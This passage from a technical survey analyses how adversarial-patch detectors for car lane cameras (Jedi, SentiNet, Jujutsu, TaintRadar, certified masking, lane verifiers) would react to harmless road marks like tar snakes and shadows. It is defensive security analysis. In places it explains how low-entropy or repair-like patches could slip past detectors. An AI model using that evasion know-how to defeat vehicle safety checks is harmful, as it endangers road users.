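Moving the window does not change this result. The tar snake's entropy peaks at only 5.3 bits, when sealant fills a fifth of the window, and falls to 3 bits when sealant fills the whole window. The shadow's entropy exceeds 5.6 bits whenever the shadow covers between about 15% and 85% of the window. A detector with a window 50 pixels wide would therefore mark a band about 35 pixels wide along the whole edge of the shadow.

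The example probably overstates the entropy of shadows, because shade dims the grain of the asphalt and so squeezes it into fewer grey levels. If the shaded half had 16 levels, the entropy would be 5.5 bits, just below the threshold. With 8 levels, it would be 5 bits, the same as for the tar snake. Low sun could give the tar snake a higher entropy than the shadow. If reflections spread the glossy sealant over 32 levels from black to white, the tar snake's window would reach 6 bits.

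### Jedi and its adjustable threshold

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) based their defence, *Jedi*, on entropy. They first compared random areas of 50 by 50 pixels from ordinary photographs with areas of the same size from adversarial patches. The patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher, but the two distributions overlapped slightly because natural scenes vary so much.

A fixed threshold worked poorly for the same reason, especially outdoors, so Jedi calculates one for each image:

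threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in known clean images. The weight w₁ reflects how much risk the operator will accept, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current image. If clean asphalt had a mean of 5 bits and a standard deviation of 0.3, weights adding up to 2 would give the 5.6-bit threshold used above. If w₂ raised the threshold on badly cracked roads, the detector would avoid many false alarms, but an attacker could hide a patch more easily by choosing such a road.

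Jedi next removes scattered clusters of marked windows, because Tarchoun and colleagues reason that naturally high entropy occurs mostly at edges and produces such clusters. This reasoning fits road marks less well than household objects, because the edge of a guard rail's shadow or a road repair can run unbroken for many metres. Jedi then uses an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to fill out the remaining clusters into complete patch outlines. The researchers trained it on the likely positions, sizes and shapes of adversarial patches. The autoencoder might drop the long, thin band along a shadow's edge or widen it into a patch.

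Finally, Jedi paints over the suspected patch with values taken from the surrounding pixels. A false positive that replaced a tar snake with plain asphalt would do little harm and might even help the lane camera, but painting over part of a real lane line would be worse.

Jedi correctly located 87% to 93% of patches in three of the four tests that Tarchoun and colleagues report. In the fourth, it located only 38.8%, while a competing gradient-based method located 73.1%. That test used outdoor photographs of people from the INRIA collection and patches designed to look like natural images. Either the busy backgrounds or the natural-looking patches could explain the low figure, and both would be relevant to a patch that imitates a road repair.

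### Two-dimensional entropy and the region-growing detector

Ordinary entropy depends on how many pixels have each grey level, not on where they lie. A window divided by a straight line into black and white halves has 1 bit, and so does a window of random black and white speckle. Two-dimensional entropy can separate them. It pairs each pixel's grey level i with the average level j of its immediate neighbours and applies the same formula to the pairs:

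H₂ = −ΣΣ p(i,j) log₂ p(i,j)

Counting eight neighbours for each pixel, the divided window now has about 1.2 bits and the speckled one about 3.5 bits if each is 50 pixels wide. Grainy asphalt should therefore score well above smooth sealant or still water. A shadow edge would still add about 1 bit because it brings a second set of grey levels into the window.

Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, use two-dimensional entropy to guide a search. Their detector protects YOLO, a widely used object detection network, against patches that hide people from it. The detector divides the image into 361 blocks and starts from the one most likely to contain a person. It gradually enlarges this region and runs YOLO on it at each step. Once YOLO has found a person, the region grows in the direction with the highest entropy, because a patch probably lies there. The detector raises an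 alarm if YOLO stops detecting the person as the region grows, because in a normal image a larger region should not make a person harder to find.

High entropy alone never triggers an alarm in this design. A busy shadow would draw the search towards it, but the detector would not raise an alarm as long as YOLO still found the person.

A version for roads could start from a short piece of lane line and check whether the line disappears as the region grows. Most tar snakes would probably pass this check, since they leave the real lines visible. Strong shadows and reflections might fail it, because they disturbed the lane detectors so much in the LanEvil tests. Speed would also be a problem. The detector needed about 1.5 seconds per image, and a lane camera running at 20 frames a second records 30 frames in that time.

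Two newer methods use related terms for different measurements. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a mask over the image and calculate the entropy of the classifier's confidence, not of the pixels. *PatchBlock* (2026) uses the mutual information between colour channels within each window, which is the number of bits that the values in one channel reveal about those in another. On a road, this may be much the same as measuring entropy, because the red, green and blue values of a grey surface are nearly identical, and the mutual information between two identical channels equals the entropy of either one. A grey shadow edge with high entropy would then also have high mutual information.

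### Gradients and Local Gradients Smoothing

A gradient measures how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, use gradients in a defence that suppresses suspicious areas without raising an alarm. It calculates the gradient at every pixel and rescales the values so that the weakest in the image is 0 and the strongest is 1. It then averages them over overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels and marks every window with an average above 0.1. Within the marked windows, it darkens each pixel:

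new value = old value × (1 − λg)

where g is the rescaled gradient and λ sets the strength, with the product λg limited to between 0 and 1. At the strongest setting, λ is 2.3, so any pixel in a marked window with a gradient above about 0.43 turns completely black. To make a patch detector out of this method, a developer could flag the frame when enough marked windows join up.

The window average helps explain why a tar snake could cause a false positive. On an otherwise smooth road, an edge two pixels wide that runs straight through a 15-pixel window occupies 30 of its 225 pixels. If the edge's gradient is 0.5, the average is 0.07, too low for the detector to mark the window. A narrow tar snake has two edges, which raise the average to 0.13, enough to mark it. A shadow from a nearby guard rail can also have two sharp edges, but the shadow of a distant power line is too blurred to produce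 a strong gradient close to the car.

The rescaling makes each score depend on what else is in the image. Fresh white lane lines usually have the sharpest edges on the road, so they would set the top of the scale and give a tar snake a low score. Where the paint has worn away, the same tar snake could have the strongest edges in the image and score close to 1. On a bare, evenly lit road with no strong edges, the grain of the asphalt could set the scale, and the software might flag most of the surface. False positives from gradients would tend to increase on roads with worn markings, where the lane camera is already least reliable.

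Lane lines themselves are an even more basic problem, because a detector that looks for sharp edges will find them on almost every marked road and so has to exclude them. The original method would turn the edges of a bright lane line black, which could damage the lane reading it was meant to protect. Naseer and colleagues designed it for photographs with one main object, where fine edges matter less for recognition.

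### Fine detail left over after smoothing

Another approach removes noise from the image and examines what the smoothing took out. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, define the residual as

R(x) = x − D(x)

where x is the original image and D(x) is the smoothed copy. They smooth the image with wavelets, which split it into coarse and fine detail so that the software can reduce the fine part. A small neural network then examines the residual and decides whether the image contains a patch, so this detector replaces the fixed window threshold with a rule learned from examples.

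In clean photographs, the residual was strongest near the centre, where the main object's edges usually lie. In attacked images, the patch stood out clearly even when it covered the centre. A road has no main object, but its whole surface is grainy, so a detector trained on ordinary photographs might treat coarse asphalt as a sign of an attack. The clean training examples included images with random noise, which should reduce this risk. However, tar snakes and flaking paint would still leave fine lines in the residual, which do not look like random noise.

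### Which harmless marks each measurement would flag

The table applies this reasoning to the six kinds of harmless mark and, for comparison, to an intact lane line. Its entries are all inferences from the formulas and the usual appearance of the marks, not measured false positive rates.

| Mark | Entropy | Gradient | Fine-detail residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar snake | Unlikely when matt; likely when low sun makes it shine | Likely, because it has two sharp edges | Likely along the edges, unlikely inside |
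| Skid mark | Possible along the sides, where dark rubber meets lighter asphalt | Possible where the sides are sharp, unlikely at the faded ends | Unlikely, since the mark keeps the asphalt's grain |
| Shadow | Likely along a strong edge | Likely for nearby objects, unlikely for distant wires | Possible at sharp edges |
| Puddle or wet glare | Unlikely in still, dark water or pure white glare; likely where the water reflects trees | Likely at the edge of bright glare | Possible where wind ripples the surface |
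| Worn or ghost marking | Possible where patches of paint remain | Possible, especially when low sun shows up a groove | Likely where the paint is flaking |
| Repair patch | Likely along the border of a new, dark patch | Likely at a sealed seam | Likely if the new surface is coarser |
| Intact lane line | Possible along the edges | Very likely | Likely along the edges |

Repair patches are a problem for all three measurements. At the border of a repair, the window contains two grainy surfaces of different brightness, as at the edge of a shadow. An adversarial patch that imitates a repair has the same kind of border, so a detector may flag it for a feature that every new repair shares. In a test on attacks, the alarm would count as correct even though the computed pattern did not cause it. Testing the detector on a clean repair patch of the same size and colour would reveal the mistake.

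Smooth marks such as matt tar snakes and still puddles can pass an entropy test but fail a gradient test. A false positive rate measured with one statistic is therefore a poor predictor of the rate with another, even on the same road.

### Published results on clean images

The region-growing detector has the best published result. Liang and colleagues tested it for person detection on 100 benign and 100 attacked images, and it flagged none of the benign images and 95 of the attacked ones. With only 100 benign images, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The result also depends on YOLO consistently finding people in clean images, so it cannot be applied to lane lines.

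Arvinte and colleagues tested the residual detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels wide. One version of the detector also flagged images that the classifier was unsure about. With a strict confidence limit, this version had a false positive rate of 17%, and for about half of 200 test images it still missed the patch in at least one of the positions the attacker tried. Without this check, the false positive rate depended heavily on how faint the patch was, as explained below.

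Local Gradients Smoothing raises no alarms, so it has no false positive rate, but its effect on clean images is a rough substitute. Naseer and colleagues found that the strongest setting reduced a classifier's accuracy on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs from 75.61% to 71.05%, a net loss of about 2,280 correct answers. The method could have altered many more images, since many changes would not affect the classifier's answer.

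The main paper on Jedi gives no false positive rate for clean images either. The closest figure is a 2.77% rate of lost predictions on ImageNet, meaning correct predictions that Jedi made wrong. This rate covers images with a patch that had failed to fool the classifier, so it does not measure how Jedi affects images without a patch.

A newer test is less favourable to Jedi. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) turned it into a detector that raises an alarm when covering the suspicious area changes the network's output. Its accuracy for single patches that fooled the network was 89% on ImageNet but only 69% on INRIA, the outdoor photographs of people. Accuracy combines false positives with missed attacks, and the paper shows the false alarm rates only as curves. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, an accuracy of 89% means that the two error rates add up to about 22%,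 so the false positive rate on ImageNet could be anywhere from 0% to 22%. The upper limit for INRIA is 62%, which is too high to be informative.

When the patches failed to fool the network, Jedi's accuracy fell to about 50% on both collections, no better than chance. This is largely due to the alarm rule. Covering a patch that has no effect usually leaves the output unchanged, so the detector raises no alarm.

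Other recent tests have broadened the range of attacks and image conditions more than the range of road surfaces. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences and leaves patches printed on physical surfaces such as clothes and cars to future work. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains detectors on part of a set of 2,000 ImageNet images and tests them after adding natural noise to both clean and patched images. Tests with this noise could show whether a detector overreacts to a grainy image from a dark road, but not how it treats a tar snake, which is a single sharp shape rather than grain across the whole image.

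### Faint patches on busy roads

The assumption that patches are busier than their surroundings is well supported for patches with no limits on colour or contrast. Tarchoun and colleagues tracked the entropy of a patch while a computer generated it. The patch started as a uniform image, but its entropy soon passed the average for natural photographs and ended close to that of random noise. When they forced the entropy down to evade Jedi, the patch's success rate fell from 64% to 8%. A colourful patch might be easier to find on a road than in a street scene, because plain asphalt has less texture than trees and buildings, and the detector can ignore everything outside the road area.

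Arvinte and colleagues tested how the residual detector performs as patches get fainter by limiting how far the attacker could change any pixel. They attacked 256 test images at each of 128 patch positions. The last column gives the false positive rate when they set the detector to catch 95% of the attacks.

| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale of 255 | Attacks that fooled the classifier | False positive rate |
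|---|---|---|
| No limit | 82.21% | 0.00% |
| 64 | 62.77% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 25.55% | 6.67% |
| 8 | 15.89% | 25.75% |

To catch the faintest patches, the detector had to flag about a quarter of the clean images. In this test, these patches also fooled the classifier much less often. The low-entropy experiment with Jedi also suggests that making a patch harder to detect weakens the attack.

The Dirty Road Patch may be able to have low entropy without losing much of its effect. Tarchoun and colleagues argue that a patch needs high entropy because it has to work on many different images and pack its whole effect into a small area. The attacker computes the road patch for one stretch of road and can spread it over a large area, and even its faintest pattern nearly always worked in simulation. Attacks on lane detection and on image classifiers are too different to compare directly, but the road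 results are a reason not to assume that a faint patch is weak. *IAP* (2025) also reports that inconspicuous patches got past six defences, including Jedi, with high success rates, although the attacker knew the details of the target network.

A narrow range of greys also limits entropy. A pattern with N grey levels has at most log₂ N bits of entropy, so one confined to 64 levels between the asphalt and the lane paint has at most 6 bits, the same as the shadow window in the earlier example. If the attacker used fewer levels, or used them unevenly, the pattern might have only 5.3 bits, the highest value for the tar snake.

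To catch that pattern, a developer would have to lower the threshold from 5.6 to about 5.2 bits. The detector would then mark many of the windows along the tar snake as well as those along the shadow. If the entropy of clean asphalt followed a normal distribution with a mean of 5 bits and a standard deviation of 0.3, about a quarter of the windows on plain road would exceed the new threshold, compared with 2.3% at 5.6 bits.

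## Detectors that read the network's response: saliency, masking and anomaly scores

A texture detector can flag a shadow that has no effect on the lane reading. Detectors that use the lane network's response should avoid many of these false alarms, because most harmless marks barely change the output. Saliency detectors look for a region that dominates the output, masking detectors cover parts of the image and check whether the output changes, and anomaly detectors check whether the network's response is unusual. As with the texture detectors, how these detectors would treat a tar snake is mostly inferred from their design.

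### A tar snake at noon and in low sun

Suppose a tar snake 8 centimetres wide runs for 30 metres beside the left lane line, 40 centimetres inside the lane. At noon the sealant is matt and black, and the lane network ignores it. The planned path lies midway between the two painted lines.

In the evening, low sun makes the tar snake look white, and the network detects it as the left lane line. This moves the calculated lane centre 20 centimetres to the right, and the car follows. The car stays within the lane, whose edge is 28.5 centimetres away on a local road and 73.5 on a highway. The lane output therefore counts as intact, and an alarm would be wrong to indicate either an attack or a corrupted lane reading. A tar snake 60 centimetres from the line would shift the path by 30 centimetres, enough for the lane output to count as corrupted on the local road but not on the highway.

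### Saliency: finding the region that drives the output

Saliency is how strongly a region of the image influences the network's output. Software can estimate it by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

M(x) = ∂F(x)/∂x

Here x is the image and F(x) is the output. In an image classifier, F(x) is the score of a label such as "cat". In a lane camera, it could be the sideways position of the planned path 20 metres ahead.

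An adversarial patch should have high saliency because it has to override the rest of the image. A real lane line should too, because the network's output is supposed to depend on it. These detectors therefore need a further test besides high saliency to justify an alarm.

SentiNet, by Chou and colleagues, cuts out the salient region and pastes it onto other images. If the region changes the network's answer on most of them, it is probably an attack. SentiNet also fills the region with a neutral pattern, such as random noise, to check that the change comes from the region's content and not just from covering part of each image.

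*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) refines this idea. Its detector averages the saliency map over small areas, so that one stray pixel can't determine the result, and draws a box around the peak, covering about a fifth of the image. It pastes the box's contents into the least salient part of two other images and flags a possible attack only if both then receive the original image's label. In a second stage, it blanks out some or all of the box in the original image and fills the gap with generated background. If the label stays the same, it withdraws the alarm.

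On a road, the paste test could mistake real lane lines for patches. At noon, the most salient region in the example is probably the painted line, not the tar snake. If the software pasted that line into another road scene, the network might well report a lane line there too. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with photographs, where the box can contain a whole small bird and the network then gives the second image the bird's label. A road version would have to leave detected lane lines out of the box. But in low sun the network detects the tar snake as a lane line, so the test would also exclude the tar snake and a patch that imitates a line.

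Without that exclusion, the glossy tar snake would probably fail the test, because the white strip misleads the network on its own road and would probably mislead it on others. The second stage would not clear the alarm, because painting over the strip returns the lane estimate to the painted line. The paste test can tell a universal patch, which works on any image, from an ordinary object, but not from a natural feature that most lane networks would follow.

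The test can also miss an attack that works in only one place. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* by running SentiNet on 978 successful attacks in which patterned glasses made a face recognition network mistake one particular person for another. SentiNet detected 0.72% of them. The attacker computes a Dirty Road Patch for one stretch of road, so it too may not mislead the network when pasted elsewhere. A road detector of this type could therefore miss the patch while flagging the harmless tar snake.

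Li and colleagues' own detector, TaintRadar, works within a single image. It fills the salient region with a neutral pattern and notes which other labels gain the most, for example the top nine. For each of these labels, it finds the part of the image that had suppressed it. In an attacked image, these parts overlap strongly because one patch suppresses all the other labels. In an ordinary photograph, they are scattered over features such as an ear or a tail, and all nine share little or no area. The detector then fills only the common area and raises an alarm if the original label drops by more than a set number of places in the ranking.

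A lane network has a few candidate lines instead of a thousand labels, so a road version would need a different measure, such as how far the detected line moves. At noon, filling a small area would probably change little, because the network could still use the rest of the painted line. In low sun, filling the tar snake would make the network detect the painted line again, and the detected line would jump 40 centimetres. TaintRadar treats this kind of change as a sign of an attack.

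SpaNN, the 2025 detector by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, uses the responses of the network's first layer and doesn't depend on the final output. It combines these responses into one map, then applies 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the strongest response. At each threshold, it keeps only the cells above it, groups neighbouring cells into clusters, and records four numbers: the number of clusters, the number of remaining cells, and two measures of how spread out the clusters are. A small neural network trained on clean and attacked images then uses the resulting 80 numbers to classify the image.

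The clustering rule would treat narrow and wide marks differently. A cell can start a cluster only if enough cells directly beside it are active. The software therefore discards a straight line one cell wide as scattered points, because each cell on it has only two active neighbours, but keeps a line three cells wide. The distant part of the tar snake might disappear while the part near the car forms one long cluster, both at noon and in the evening. Whether the final network would classify that cluster as a patch depends on its training images. For person detection, Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the 614 training images in the INRIA collection, which contains photographs of people, not road surfaces.

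### Masking: covering parts of the image

If a patch controls the output, covering the patch should change the output. Themis, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues used for comparison, slides a window over the first layer's responses to find unusually active areas. It covers each area in turn and raises an alarm if the output changes. ObjectSeeker covers parts of the image without trying to locate the patch. In the same group's tests, it divided the image with 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines, covered the area on each side of each line, and ran the network on all 120 masked copies. An object that appears in a masked copy but matches nothing in the original output suggests that a patch was hiding it.

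Masking the tar snake at noon doesn't change the output, because the network wasn't using it. But when a mask covers part of the painted line, the network may follow the nearest parallel edge, which is the tar snake. That shifts the output and can cause a false alarm, even though the tar snake doesn't affect the lane reading when nothing is masked. On a road without a tar snake, the network would be more likely to bridge the gap from the visible paint.

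In low sun, covering the tar snake returns the detected line to the paint and moves the path by 20 centimetres. A detector that reacts to any change would raise an alarm, but one with a tolerance of 25 centimetres would ignore both this change and the opposite jump at noon. An attacker could then shift the path by up to 25 centimetres without an alarm, but on a local road the car would still be inside its lane.

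A mask can also be too small. One that covers 3 metres of road hides only a tenth of this tar snake, and the remaining 27 metres may be enough to hold the lane estimate in the wrong place. The detector would then raise no alarm because of the mask's size, not because the mark is harmless. Small masks could easily miss a Dirty Road Patch as well, since it is about as long as this tar snake and often works even when reduced to a few small pieces.

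### Certified detection and the size of the patch

Certified detection uses masking to provide a mathematical guarantee. The developer chooses the largest patch to protect against, then a set of masks such that, wherever a patch of that size lies, at least one mask fully covers it. The network processes every masked copy of the image, and the detector raises an alarm if any two outputs disagree. Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe ViP, an image classification method that uses this rule.

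The guarantee holds when every masked copy of a clean frame gives the correct lane lines. If an attacker adds a patch to such a frame, one of the masks hides it completely, so the copy with that mask is identical to its clean version and still gives the correct lines. If the patch bends the lines in any other copy, the two outputs disagree and the alarm sounds.

The guarantee applies only to frames for which the network gives the same answer on every masked copy when no patch is present. If the answers differ on a clean frame, the detector raises a false alarm, so the false positive rate is the share of clean frames on which hiding some part of the image changes the answer.

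Larger patches need larger masks. If the masks move in steps of s pixels and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. The table applies this formula to a square image 500 pixels wide with steps of 50 pixels. The chance that a single mask changes the output is an invented figure, and the last column assumes that the masks fail independently.

| Largest patch | Mask | Number of masks | Share of image hidden by each | Chance that one mask changes the output | Clean frames flagged |
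|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 × 51 pixels | 100 × 100 | 81 | 4% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 151 × 151 pixels | 200 × 200 | 49 | 16% | 1% | 39% |

Real masks overlap, so their errors tend to occur on the same frames and the totals would be lower. The direction should be the same on most roads. Protecting against a larger patch takes fewer masks, but each mask hides more of the lane lines, so the network is more likely to mistake a tar snake or a shadow for one.

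This method would be hard to use against a patch as large as the Dirty Road Patch, which is wide enough to cover both lane lines. For the example camera from the previous section, the stretch from 6 to 42 metres ahead fills about 86% of the image height between the 6-metre point and the horizon. A mask that covers such a patch would hide nearly all the paint the network needs, even on a perfect road. The detector would then either raise an alarm on almost every frame or have to treat "no lane found" as agreeing with every other answer, which would weaken the guarantee.

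Many lane networks perform segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel, which makes a strict agreement rule even harder to satisfy. An image of 1,024 by 512 pixels has 524,288 labels, and a change to just one label at the edge of a lane line would count as a disagreement. Comparing the fitted lane lines with a tolerance in centimetres would avoid this.

Filling the gaps could reduce the disagreements further. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) describes a defence by Yatsura and colleagues that reconstructs each masked region from the visible part of the image before segmentation. The reconstruction might continue the painted line across the gap, which would leave the output unchanged. It might also extend the tar snake as a white line.

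### Defensive patches: adding something to the image

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds small test patterns to the image instead of covering parts of it. Its detector protects networks that find people and other objects. It first looks for objects that the network detected with a confidence above about 5% but below its reporting threshold. An attack that hides a person often leaves such low-confidence detections. If there are none, the detector treats the image as clean and stops.

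If there is a trace, the software places a "canary" beside it, such as a small picture of a zebra that the network recognises in clean images but easily misses near an adversarial patch. If the network misses the zebra, the detector raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if a person appears in the output only after the software adds a "woodpecker", another type of pattern, which counteracts the patch.

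A road version could use a short artificial lane line as the canary. Some time between noon and evening, when the sealant has begun to shine, the network may well half-detect the tar snake as a line. The software would then place the canary next to it, and the bright strip might distort the reading of the canary and cause a false alarm. The woodpecker could be worse, because it is meant to help the network report things it had nearly detected, and it might turn the tar snake into a reported line. Both patterns would have more chances to fail on a road with many faint lines, though this is inferred from their design and has not been measured.

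### Anomaly scores: uncertain or unfamiliar

An anomaly score measures how unlike the training data an image region or a network response is. Maag and Fischer calculate theirs from the uncertainty of a segmentation network. For every pixel, the network gives a probability for each class, such as road, car or pavement. Their software calculates the entropy of these probabilities with the formula used for grey levels in the previous section. A pixel that is 99% road and 1% lane line has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, while an even split gives 1 bit. The software averages the entropy and two similar measures over the whole image, then passes these averages and the average probability of each class to a simple classifier.

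The tar snake would hardly affect such an average. If it is 8 centimetres wide and visible all the way from 6 metres ahead to the horizon, it covers about 1,100 pixels in the example camera, or 0.2% of an image of 1,024 by 512 pixels. Even if the network were completely undecided about all of them, the average entropy would rise by only about 0.002 bits. Suppose that clean images average 0.20 bits with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the detector flags any image more than two standard deviations from that average. The tar snake would have almost no chance of causing an alarm by itself. Glare that left the network undecided over 5% of the image could add up to 0.05 bits, which would be enough to cause one.

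A detector that scored small regions separately would be better at finding small patches, but it would also react to the tar snake. Its score would probably peak when the sealant is partly shiny and the network's confidence is lowest. In full evening glare, the network might output a lane line with high confidence, and the score would fall again even though the lane estimate was wrong.

Some attacks also make the network more certain than usual. Maag and Fischer found that one repeated whole-image attack produced large areas with a single, confident label. Two of their classifiers learn only from clean images and flag anything unusual. Such classifiers will react to unusually high certainty as well as unusually low certainty, so an exceptionally plain road could also seem abnormal. They have no information about intent, and a tar snake missing from the training images is as unfamiliar as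 a patch. Adding sealed roads to the training data should help, but rarer marks would remain unfamiliar.

Maag and Fischer tested the method on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German towns, and on Pascal VOC, a general photograph collection. They report accuracies of up to 100%, but these use the threshold that gave the best result on each test, which a developer could not know in advance. For a fairer comparison, they also fixed the false alarm rate at 5% of clean images, or 25 of the 500 validation images in Cityscapes, and measured how many attacks the detector caught at that rate.

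Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) present a detector in *AD²* that looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping camera views and between two consecutive frames. It classifies the scene as clean or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added to the digital image. They trained and tested the detector in the CARLA simulator.

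A tar snake should pass a consistency check because it lies in the same place on the road in every view and moves smoothly from frame to frame. A printed road patch would pass for the same reason. Glare is less predictable because a reflection shifts with the camera's position, so two cameras can record it in different places. Consistency checks may therefore cause few false alarms at most harmless marks, but they are designed to detect tampering with the camera, not the road.

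### False positive rates on photographs

The table below gives the published false-alarm rates for the detectors that change or compare images. Each rate is the share of attack-free images or frames that the detector flagged, and none comes from a road test.

| Detector | Attack-free test data | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TaintRadar | 400 ImageNet photographs | 6.25% |
| TaintRadar | 200 face images | 5.50% |
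| TaintRadar | 600 video frames of a banana | 0.17% |
| SentiNet, as rerun by Chen and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 7.66% |
| Jujutsu, first stage only | Four photograph collections | 3.33% on average |
| Jujutsu, both stages | The same four collections | 0.71% on average |
| Canary alone | 6,071 photographs | 4.9% |
| Woodpecker alone | The same 6,071 photographs | 1.4% |
| Canary and woodpecker together | The same 6,071 photographs | 5.5% |
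| ObjectSeeker | The same 6,071 photographs | 28.2% |

Li and colleagues chose TaintRadar's settings on separate clean images to give a false positive rate of about 6%, so the results of 5.50% and 6.25% mainly show that the settings gave about the same rate on similar images. With 11 false positives among 200 faces, the true rate for faces could be between about 3% and 10%. The lower rate for video comes from one flagged frame out of 600, but all the frames came from five videos of the same banana, so they are much weaker evidence than 600 separate scenes. TaintRadar detected only 73.42% of the attacks with patterned glasses, compared with more than 90% of the ImageNet patches in most settings.

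The rates behind Jujutsu's average differ widely between collections. The first stage flagged no images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and about 0.5% in Places365, which contains scenes such as patios and restaurants. It flagged about 4% in ImageNet and between 8% and 9% in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Chen and colleagues explain that the salient box often contains a whole object in ImageNet and ImageNette, but only part of a face or scene in the other two. A road image could resemble either case, since the box might contain a complete lane dash or only a short piece of a long line.

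The second stage lowered the average false positive rate to 0.71% when it replaced the whole box and to less than 0.5% when it replaced half. However, replacing only half reduced the share of attacks caught from 96% to about 92%, so the detector missed about twice as many.

Feng and colleagues' results are useful because they tested several methods on the same photographs. ObjectSeeker flagged 20 times as many clean images as the woodpecker did. It covers large parts of every image, which can cut a person in half and change the output without any attack. SAC, which learns what known patches look like, had the lowest false positive rate, 0.4%. But it found few patches made with unfamiliar methods, so the low rate is weak evidence of its value as a detector.

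Newer results cover more patches and datasets, but they also include no labelled road marks. SpaNN's accuracy for single patches that fooled the network was 96.7% on ImageNet, 90.2% on INRIA and 86.1% on Pascal VOC. By the same calculation as for Jedi, its false positive rate could be at most 6.7%, 19.7% and 27.7% respectively.

Themis scored 97.7% on ImageNet, slightly higher than SpaNN, but its accuracy fell to 59.2% for patches that failed to fool the network, while SpaNN's stayed at 96.4%. Byrd Victorica and colleagues count this as an advantage for SpaNN, because it can warn of an attack before the attack succeeds. Themis may do better on harmless marks because, like Jedi, it ignores patches that have no effect on the output, a check that SpaNN lacks. It would therefore ignore a matt tar snake, as long as no mask hid the lane line.

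*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trains ordinary classifiers on the responses of standard image recognition networks to separate clean images from patched ones. On COCO photographs, classifiers that used the VGG16 network were 97% to 100% accurate when the test patch was one they had trained on. The vision transformer, a newer design, generalised better to unfamiliar patches. The training data includes no harmless objects that resemble patches, so the classifier is not trained to distinguish a patch from a tar snake.

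### A verifier for detected lanes

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) reports the test closest to the problem of harmless road marks. Its verifier classifies each detected lane line separately as real or fake. It uses the camera image along the line and needs no access to the lane network's internals.

The software fits a smooth curve to the detected points. At each point on the curve, it takes a short row of pixels at right angles to the line. It stacks these rows into a straight strip of 128 by 40 pixels, which removes the effects of bends and perspective. A small three-layer neural network then classifies the strip. A real lane line should appear as a straight band of paint down the middle, while a line that exists only in the lane network's output should show mostly bare asphalt.

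Xu and colleagues took their real examples from the labelled lines in TuSimple, the highway dataset with no category for road damage. For the fake examples, they drew curves that start on a real line and veer away from it. They then attacked LaneNet, a segmentation-based lane detector, on the TuSimple test images. In one attack, they could change every pixel in the image by up to 8 levels out of 255. In the other two, they could change the pixels inside a square patch without limit. One patch stayed the same size in the image, and the other shrank with distance, as a real object about 0.9 metres wide on the road would. In adaptive attacks, the attacker also tries to fool the verifier.

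The table shows how many fake lanes the verifier missed at four threshold settings.

| Real lanes wrongly flagged | Whole-image attack | Adaptive whole-image attack | Adaptive patch, fixed size | Adaptive patch, scaled with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

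Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would make the verifier miss about five times as many of the scaled patches. These rates are per lane line. If each image contained four lines and errors were independent, about 19% of images would have at least one false positive at the 5% rate, and about 4% would at the 1% rate. The verifier added about 3 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for a car.

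The patch results are probably too favourable. The patches changed LaneNet's output only in a small area around them and did not create the complete fake line the attacker wanted. To keep the test stable, Xu and colleagues gave the verifier the attacker's intended line instead of the line LaneNet had detected. Much of that intended line could run over bare asphalt, which makes it easier to reject than a short bend in a real line. They also point out that their patches were much smaller than the Dirty Road Patch and had no colour limits, so the test does not show how well the verifier would detect that attack.

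The false positive rates count only real lane lines that the verifier rejected. If LaneNet reported a tar snake as a lane line and the verifier rejected it, the rejection would not count as a false positive, because a tar snake is not a real lane line. The verifier would be right to reject the line, but treating the rejection as a sign of an attack would be a false alarm. None of the tests in this section used images with labels for tar snakes, skid marks or the other harmless marks.

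At noon, the verifier would examine the painted line in the example, but the tar snake might still fall inside the strip as a dark, winding band next to the paint. If the training strips contained few such bands, the verifier could reject the real lane line, and the car would lose correct information because of a mark that LaneNet had ignored. In low sun, LaneNet would pass the tar snake itself to the verifier. Its strip would show a bright band about as wide as a painted line. The verifier might accept this band as a real line, and the car would then follow the tar snake without raising an alarm.

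## From false positives per image to false alarms per kilometre

Researchers report false positives per image or per lane line, while a driver would notice alarms per kilometre or per hour. The conversion requires the car's speed, the number of images the detector checks each second, and an assumption about how often one harmless mark sets off the detector in successive images. That assumption can change the result by a factor of several hundred, and tests on separate photographs cannot be used to check it. The conversions below are calculations, and only the lane departure warning rates near the end were measured on a road.

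### Flagged frames per kilometre

If a detector checks f frames a second and the car travels at v kilometres per hour, then

frames per kilometre = 3,600 × f / v

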